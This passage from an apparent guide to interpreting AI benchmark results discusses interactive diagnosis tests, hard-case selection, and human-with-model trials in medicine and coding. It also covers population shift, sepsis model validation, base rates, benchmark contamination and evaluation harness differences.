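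Ravenda and colleagues also ran a third version to find out whether the models asked the wrong questions or misread the answers. They took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, which had done best at questioning, removed its diagnoses and asked every other model to finish the cases. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were correct or partly correct.

| Model | Whole case | Own questioning | GLM 5.3 Flash's questioning |
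|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points when it had to do its own questioning. GPT-6 Luna fell from first place to third, so the form of the test affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. The weaker models improved most when they received GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations, and Llama 4 Scout's score doubled. This suggests the weaker models had lost many cases by failing to ask for the decisive facts. All the models still scored lower than when they were given the whole case, because GLM 5.3 Flash had not uncovered everything either.

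The size of the loss depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They told the simulated patient to answer briefly and volunteer nothing, because a talkative patient would reveal the details of the case without being asked. Many real patients say more, and a model's score might fall less with them. The whole-case version also includes every test the treating doctors chose to run, and some of those results nearly reveal the diagnosis. Memory may also contribute, because the cases date back as far as 1992 and a model trained on a published report is more likely to recognise it from the full details than from one sentence.

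Ravenda and colleagues also count partly correct diagnoses as successes. GLM 5.3 Flash's 54.4% consists of 36.6% fully correct and 17.8% partly correct answers. This makes the scores look high beside those of Zhan and colleagues, who count only exact diagnoses. It doesn't cause the loss between the two versions, because both are scored by the same rule.

The evidence doesn't provide a standard amount to subtract from scores on complete cases to account for questioning. The average loss was 12.75 points in one study and at least 24.8 for every model in the other, and the review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a third result, a fall from 82% on vignettes to 62.7% in dialogue. The studies used different cases, models and simulated patients. The direction was the same in all three, and every model in both of the newer studies did worse when it had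 to ask questions.

Which score matters depends on how the system will be used. A hospital that wants a second opinion on completed files should look at whole-case scores, ideally on records like its own. For an app that takes a patient's history, the questioning scores are more relevant, though a scripted patient is still a poor guide to how people will use the app.

### Cases chosen because they are hard

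Some testers pick cases they expect models to fail. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems 32 cases from real clinical practice, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology. The best two systems, Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, each passed 8 of the 32. For each case, the systems received a short vignette, nearly always with the patient's own X-ray or scan, rather than the raw records.

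A case qualified only if it had a feature that the clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that conflicts with the X-ray. Several of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were answers that systems had given when they had no options to choose from. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody should read the failure rates as everyday error rates.

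A system's score on ClinEdge can be far from its overall rate of correct answers. Suppose a system handles 95% of ordinary cases correctly and 25% of cases like those in ClinEdge. If one patient in 50 has such a case, the system is right for 93.6% of patients (0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 25%). If one in five does, it is right for 81%. ClinEdge provides only the 25% figure, so a reader who wants the overall rate also needs the system's accuracy on ordinary cases and the share of patients with ClinEdge-type cases, both from other sources.

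Scores on hard cases also need a human comparison. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle this material, but they didn't test any trainees. Without that comparison, a score of 8 out of 32 could mean that the systems are much worse than doctors or that the cases are hard for doctors too.

The test is more useful for studying how systems fail, although its pass rate can't be used to estimate their ordinary performance. All seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong option. A patient who checks one chatbot's answer with another may therefore get the same mistake twice.

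Selection can also distort comparisons between models. If a tester tries cases on one model and keeps only those it fails, that model will score close to zero on the finished test, and a rival with different weaknesses will look better than it is. To judge a comparison, readers need to know whether the testers chose cases before or after seeing models' answers, and which models they used.

### Two tests of paid work

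Outside medicine, two tests of paid work give very different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's GDPval counts how often a model's work beats or ties an industry expert's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how many freelance projects an AI agent completes to a professional standard.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported that even GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5, won or tied on 13.7% of GDPval tasks. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index and the best agent completed 2.5%.

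Both tests now have results for newer models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second on its own version of GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the same order in July 2026, but with scores of 8.3% and 6.3%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 240 freelance projects from 23 fields |
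| Typical deliverables | Documents, slides, diagrams, spreadsheets | 3D models, designs, videos, audio, web applications |
| Standard | Wins or ties against an expert's work | At least as good as a paid professional's work |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | First, with a rating of 1890 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Second | 6.3% |

The two scores for Opus 4.8 aren't on the same kind of scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* reports Elo ratings, which come from blind comparisons of pairs of answers. An Elo rating predicts how often one competitor will beat another. Converting Opus 4.8's rating of 1890 into a share of tasks done to a professional standard would therefore require a rating for the professionals.

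The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ a great deal. GDPval covers the work of lawyers, nurses and software developers, among others, and TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the example of emailing a reply to a dissatisfied customer. The Remote Labor Index includes projects in architecture, animation and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. A model can produce most of GDPval's deliverables by writing text or code, whereas an agent that makes an animation also has to judge how it looks.

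The standards look similar, since both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and accept a tie. But a long project gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts that must all be right, and an agent gets each part right 80% of the time independently of the others, it will complete only about 11% of such projects (0.8¹⁰). The type and length of the work probably explain more of the gap than the wording of the standard. Separate scores for the index's data-analysis projects, which are closest to GDPval's tasks, would help test this.

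Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in the July results, up from the previous best of 4.17%, though the testers also used stronger scaffolds, so the models don't account for all of the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. A score of 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects, but no whole number of projects gives 16.1%, so 15.8% is safer to quote.

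A company that wants help with reports and spreadsheets will learn more from GDPval, and one that buys animation or product design will learn more from the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, someone has already written the assignment and gathered the material, just as a vignette's author has already written up the patient's case. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI plans tests of more industries and of interactive workflows.

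## Checking whether a person was using the system

People using a model can score much lower than the model does alone, even on the same cases, because they decide what to tell it, what to ask and which of its suggestions to believe. A patient might leave out the most important symptom, ask only whether stress could be the cause, or ignore a correct warning.

### The same scenarios with and without people

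*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) measured both kinds of score on ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

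The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in up to two scenarios each. They randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Everyone had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that led to their choice. Each group gave 600 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

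| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition, named by the model in a participant's chat | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Relevant condition, participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Level of care, model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Level of care, participant's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

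On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, over 60 percentage points more than the participants who used them. For the level of care, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the participants, and for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance.

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one (odds of 0.5), the control group's odds were 0.88, or a success rate of about 47%.

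The 94.9% and the 34.5% come from the same questions and the same list of correct conditions, but the scoring may have favoured the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed four or five would have had more chances to match, which could explain part of the 60-point gap. For the level of care, each answer was a single choice out of five, so the 12-point gap is the fairer comparison. Bean and colleagues planned the comparison with the control group from the start, but added the model-only runs after registering their study plan.

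### What happened in the conversations

The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. Participants named one in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. More of the loss therefore came from participants not adopting correct suggestions than from the models not making them.

Participants had little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. The conditions that participants listed were right 38.7% of the time, slightly more often than if they had copied suggestions at random.

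Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors get such facts by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of them from the referral letter and the patient's history alone.

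Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such bleeding, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency by the model. The advice to the first participant was still a serious mistake, since those three symptoms can also mean meningitis.

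The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, better than the real participants on both. Their scores were also a poor guide to which of the ten scenarios people would find hard. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and weakly related for choosing the level of care.

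One reason is that the simulated users were all GPT-4o with the same instructions, so they behaved alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated user chose the right level of care in either all ten runs or none. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge also can't remove what it learned in training, which probably helped it to mention the right symptoms and recognise a good suggestion. The interactive tests with scripted patients in the previous section may therefore overestimate what real patients would achieve.

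### Newer trials with patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A current model might ask better questions or say more clearly which condition is most likely. The 2026 trials of newer chatbots measured other things, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This suggests the design of the conversation matters, but every group used AI and nobody had to identify a condition. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories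 from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a chat on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats. That study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They offered a chatbot before the appointment to a randomly chosen half of some doctors' patients, and only 17% of those patients used it. The offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. If the offer affected only the people who used the chatbot, the effect on them was about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17). Both figures are correct, but a hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the first, because the second applies only to the kind of patient who chooses to use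 it. Neither figure shows whether patients were better off, because some of those who went without a prescription may have needed one.

### Software developers

In early 2025, when scores on coding benchmarks were rising quickly, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

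The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to need 24% less time, and afterwards they believed they had needed 20% less. Users' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor substitute for timing their work.

This trial doesn't isolate the effect of the person as well as Bean and colleagues' study does. Coding benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with automatic tests, whereas these developers worked on large projects with strict human reviewers and already knew the code well. The results of trials with people also depend on the tasks. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server.

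METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time taken in either group.

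METR believes the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made recruitment harder. It calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. The 19% slowdown shouldn't be used to describe current tools, and the second trial doesn't give a reliable replacement.

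METR researcher Kwa (2026) got a much higher estimate from company data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa infers that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output there. Others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but Becker and colleagues warn that AI can lead developers to write longer code that does the same job.

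### Clinicians in Kenya

Professionals have also done better with a model in their actual work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must look at a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

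How the tool fits into the clinicians' work probably contributed to this result. With an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic.

UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* lists OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, as the study's funder, and seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better.

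*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda, which followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, though OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

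Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with AI. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

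Like the participants in Bean and colleagues' study, the clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed only 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% in part.

### Which number answers which policy question

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a team of a person and a model is worth keeping only if it does better than either alone. In the six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with a model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, a team did better than either the person or the model alone.

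The model-only score would hold in practice only if the model got the same input there. Bean and colleagues' model-only score of 94.9% came from giving the model a complete written scenario, which a patient at home doesn't have, so a health service couldn't match that score by removing the patient from the process.

Readers should use the score of whoever will give the final answer under the policy being considered, and compare it with what would happen without that policy.

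| Policy question | Number to use |
|---|---|
| Should a health service offer the public a chatbot? | Results of people offered the chatbot, compared with people using their usual resources |
| Should a model do a task with no person involved? | The model's own score, on the input it would get in practice |
| Should a clinic give its clinicians a model? | Results of clinicians with the model, compared with clinicians without it |
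| Should a clinic keep a clinician in the process or let the model decide? | Results of the clinician alone, the model alone and both together |
| Is it worth improving the interface or training the users? | The gap between the model alone and people using it, on the same cases |

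## Comparing the populations: case mix, base rates, language and date

Two testers can give the same system the same kind of case, with no person in between, and still report different scores because the items or people in their tests come from different distributions. This difference is called population shift. A reader can often correct for it with simple arithmetic if both reports give enough detail.

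### Case mix

Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard cases. It scores 86% on a test with 80% easy cases (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%) and 63.5% on a test with 30% easy cases (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%). Its accuracy on each type of case is the same in both tests, so the 22.5-point gap comes entirely from the case mix.

Averaging each report's accuracy on easy and hard cases using the same mix removes the gap. With half easy and half hard cases, both tests give 72.5%. If a gap remained, the mix of easy and hard cases couldn't explain it. Any common mix works for this check, but predicting the system's accuracy in a particular hospital requires that hospital's mix, which may be very different from the tests' mix if the testers chose their cases for difficulty.

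This only works if both reports give the accuracy for each group and define the groups the same way. Testers may disagree about which cases are "hard" or "easy", so groups that anyone can identify, such as age bands or medical specialties, are more useful. Reports should also give the number of cases in each group, since an accuracy based on five cases is unreliable.

Even without separate accuracies for easy and hard cases, a reader can calculate the most that case mix could change a score. With two groups, the gap caused by the mix is the difference in the share of hard cases times the difference in accuracy between easy and hard cases, here 0.5 × 45 points. Those accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so if one test has 10 percentage points more hard cases, the mix can lower its score by at most 10 points.

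Some scores can't be reweighted like this. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which studies of tools that predict an illness often report. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the illness a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 for emergency patients who were not admitted, and 0.75 for those who were.

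The overall figure is high partly because it also compares patients from different groups. By the study's counts, about half of the pairs consist of an admitted emergency patient with sepsis and an emergency patient without sepsis who was not admitted, and most of these are probably easy to rank. A study of admitted emergency patients alone would have reported 0.75 for the same model.

### Base rates

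The base rate is the share of cases that are positive. A test's sensitivity is the share of positive cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of negative cases it does not flag. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the test flags 450 of them and 50 of the others, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 have it, the test flags 18 of them and 98 of the others, so about 16% of its positive results are correct (18 ÷ 116).

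The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV). A developer who tests on a balanced set can truthfully report 90%, and a hospital can just as truthfully report that five out of six alerts are false. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate the PPV for another base rate p:

PPV = sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

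Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, provide the figures to do this for four American health systems. They used 227,091 hospital visits to test the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a hospital records software company. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model. For each health system, Wong, Currey and colleagues chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table gives the formula's results with a sepsis rate of 5% at every health system. These values could be off by a few points because the published specificities are rounded.

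| Health system | Sepsis rate (%) | AUROC | Specificity (%) | PPV (%) | PPV at a 5% sepsis rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 83 | 13 | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4 | 0.85 | 88 | 26 | 21 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5 | 0.90 | 94 | 25 | 34 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 0.92 | 96 | 20 | 44 |

Oregon had the highest PPV, but only because sepsis was more common there. When the sites are reweighted to the same sepsis rate, MetroHealth has the highest PPV and Oregon the third highest. Reweighting also widens the range of PPVs from 13–26% to 16–44%, so the different base rates had obscured part of the difference between sites.

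Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does worse at Michigan and Oregon because these referral centres have more complex patients, and because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict. If so, sensitivity and specificity depend on the patients too, and the last column is only a rough guide to what would happen if a hospital's sepsis rate changed. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four weren't running exactly the same model.

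Exclusions also change the population. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

### The first Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model became a well-known example of a model scoring lower elsewhere than its developer reported. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model sent alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

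The two tests differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in their patients, so the gap can't be attributed to Michigan's patients alone. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used stricter clinical criteria and excluded the model's scores after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

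Later studies show that each of these differences can be large. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on their patients, using one definition of sepsis, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. The site alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in 2021. Dutta and colleagues compared the second version's scores for the same patients against three definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. When they ignored predictions made after a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors often do when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the middle definition was 0.75. Nobody has published the figures needed to divide the 2021 gap among these causes.

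Epic released the second version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This time, outside evaluations found similar values, from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version's 0.63 therefore doesn't apply to the current model, though Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Readers who compare AUROCs for such models should also check whether the testers counted hospital visits or individual predictions. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. At Emory, the second version's AUROC was 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once and 0.76 when they counted every prediction during the stay.

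### Language

Patients who write in different languages are different populations, even if they have the same illnesses. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 vignettes in French, translated them into English and gave both versions to five models. Two physicians graded the diagnosis and the reasoning on an 18-point scale.

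Four of the five models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points lower in French than in English, or 2% to 5% of the scale. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the five, showed no overall difference. Most of the lost points were for reasoning. On the final diagnosis alone, only Llama-3.1-405B did significantly worse in French. It received full marks in 63.3% of gradings in French and 68.1% in English.

These are small effects, so language alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap between an English and a French test. The physicians could also see which language they were grading, which may have influenced their marks for reasoning and expression. The result may not apply to languages that are rare in training data. Translation keeps the illnesses the same, whereas French and American hospitals would differ in their patients and treatment guidelines as well as in language.

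### Date and contamination

The date of a test matters because patients and medical practice change, although Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the sepsis model's performance over almost six months. For language models, the date also affects whether the test items were in the training data. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on questions that were not in the data for a model trained in 2022, which would make the same test easier for the later model.

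*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this contamination can happen. When developers collect training data from the web, they may pick up a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Similar questions can also enter through the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions, and some developers may add test items on purpose. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases get through.

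*Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro in a large collection of web text used for training. These percentages don't measure how much any score rose, because a model doesn't memorize everything in its training data and could have answered many of the questions without having seen them.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by deliberately contaminating a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment trained one version on clean examples alone and another on clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3%, still getting almost half the items wrong after seeing each one three times.

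### How testers look for contamination

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data because most developers don't publish it. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common alternatives. One is to alter known questions and see whether the score drops. The other is to compare scores on questions published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered 68 medical examination questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. But the new questions are harder, because a model can no longer recognise the right answer and has to reject every other option. Part of the drop is therefore due to the harder format rather than contamination,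 and without results from doctors nobody knows how much.

Changing the names in a puzzle leaves its difficulty much the same. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a set of logic puzzles, turning "animal" into "angel", for example. Falcon3 10B did significantly worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no sign of contamination, and its score with an ordinary prompt rose from 89.7% to 99.3%.

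Newer models can still score much lower on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper points out that training a model on many similar tasks can cause such drops, even if the developer used no test items. The changes may also have made some tasks harder.

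Comparisons by date have found a smaller effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used scores on MATH-500 to predict scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. If later models had trained on the competition's problems, they should have beaten the prediction by more than earlier models did. Across 90 results, the difference was positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The paper doesn't rule out modest contamination. If later models had also seen more of MATH-500, the prediction would have been too high, hiding part of the effect.

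Developers sometimes check whether overlap between test items and training data affects their own models' scores. *IronLLM* (2026) removed the overlapping items and found that scores on most benchmarks changed by no more than 2.5 points, and that several went up.

### Models that recite the test

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model writing out test items it wasn't given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for this in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, along with their answers. It recited 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in one case copied the misspelling "examble".

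The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is probably too large, because a model might have solved some of the recited problems without having seen them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. It had recited 80.1% of the problems, and the corrected score counts only right answers to the remaining 19.9%. Its accuracy on those problems was about 86% (17.2 ÷ 19.9), about 5 points below its original score.

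The 86% may also be too high. The researchers counted an item as seen only if ERNIE reproduced the whole question and answer, so it may have seen many of the remaining problems too. Measuring how well it does on unfamiliar problems would require new ones of the same difficulty.

Contamination can raise one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all, so no standard amount can be subtracted to correct for it. It was one of OpenAI's reasons for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026). Keeping a test private should help, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that it had little effect on how soon the best models became impossible to tell apart. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks in their sample were private.

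When a model scores lower on a new test than on an old one, a reader can compare it with an older model trained before either test came out. Suppose the current model's score drops by 15 points and the older model's by 8. The older model can't have seen either test, so its drop suggests that the new questions are harder. That leaves about 7 points that contamination might explain. This is a rough estimate, because harder questions may not lower both models' scores by the same amount.

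## Comparing prompts and answer formats, and rerunning a test with one change at a time

Two tests may also differ in the wording of the prompt or the answer format. Readers can see such differences if both testers publish their prompts, but they usually can't tell how much each one affects the score. To find out, someone has to rerun the test and change one thing at a time.

### One examination, three harnesses

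The 14.9-point gap between LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores came to light in 2023, when visitors to Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that the model scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face looked for the cause by running several models through three harnesses. The first came from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and Meta had used an adapted version of it. The second was Stanford's HELM. The third, which the leaderboard used, came from the research nonprofit EleutherAI.

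All three harnesses gave the model the same questions, preceded by the same five solved examples. Their prompts differed only in small ways. Only Berkeley's and Stanford's opened with a line naming the subject of the questions. Stanford and EleutherAI put "Question" before each question, and EleutherAI also put "Choices" before the options.

The harnesses differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Berkeley's code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter, even if some other token was more probable. Stanford's code had the model generate text and marked the answer wrong unless the model produced the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the option's text, so an option's length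 and wording could affect whether it was chosen. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Model | Berkeley | Stanford | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B in the first two harnesses and lost to it in the third. The two weakest models in the table scored higher with EleutherAI's code. When they had to pick a letter, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because they recognised some right answers but couldn't connect them to letters. Because changing the harness affects models differently, no fixed correction could convert scores from one harness to another.

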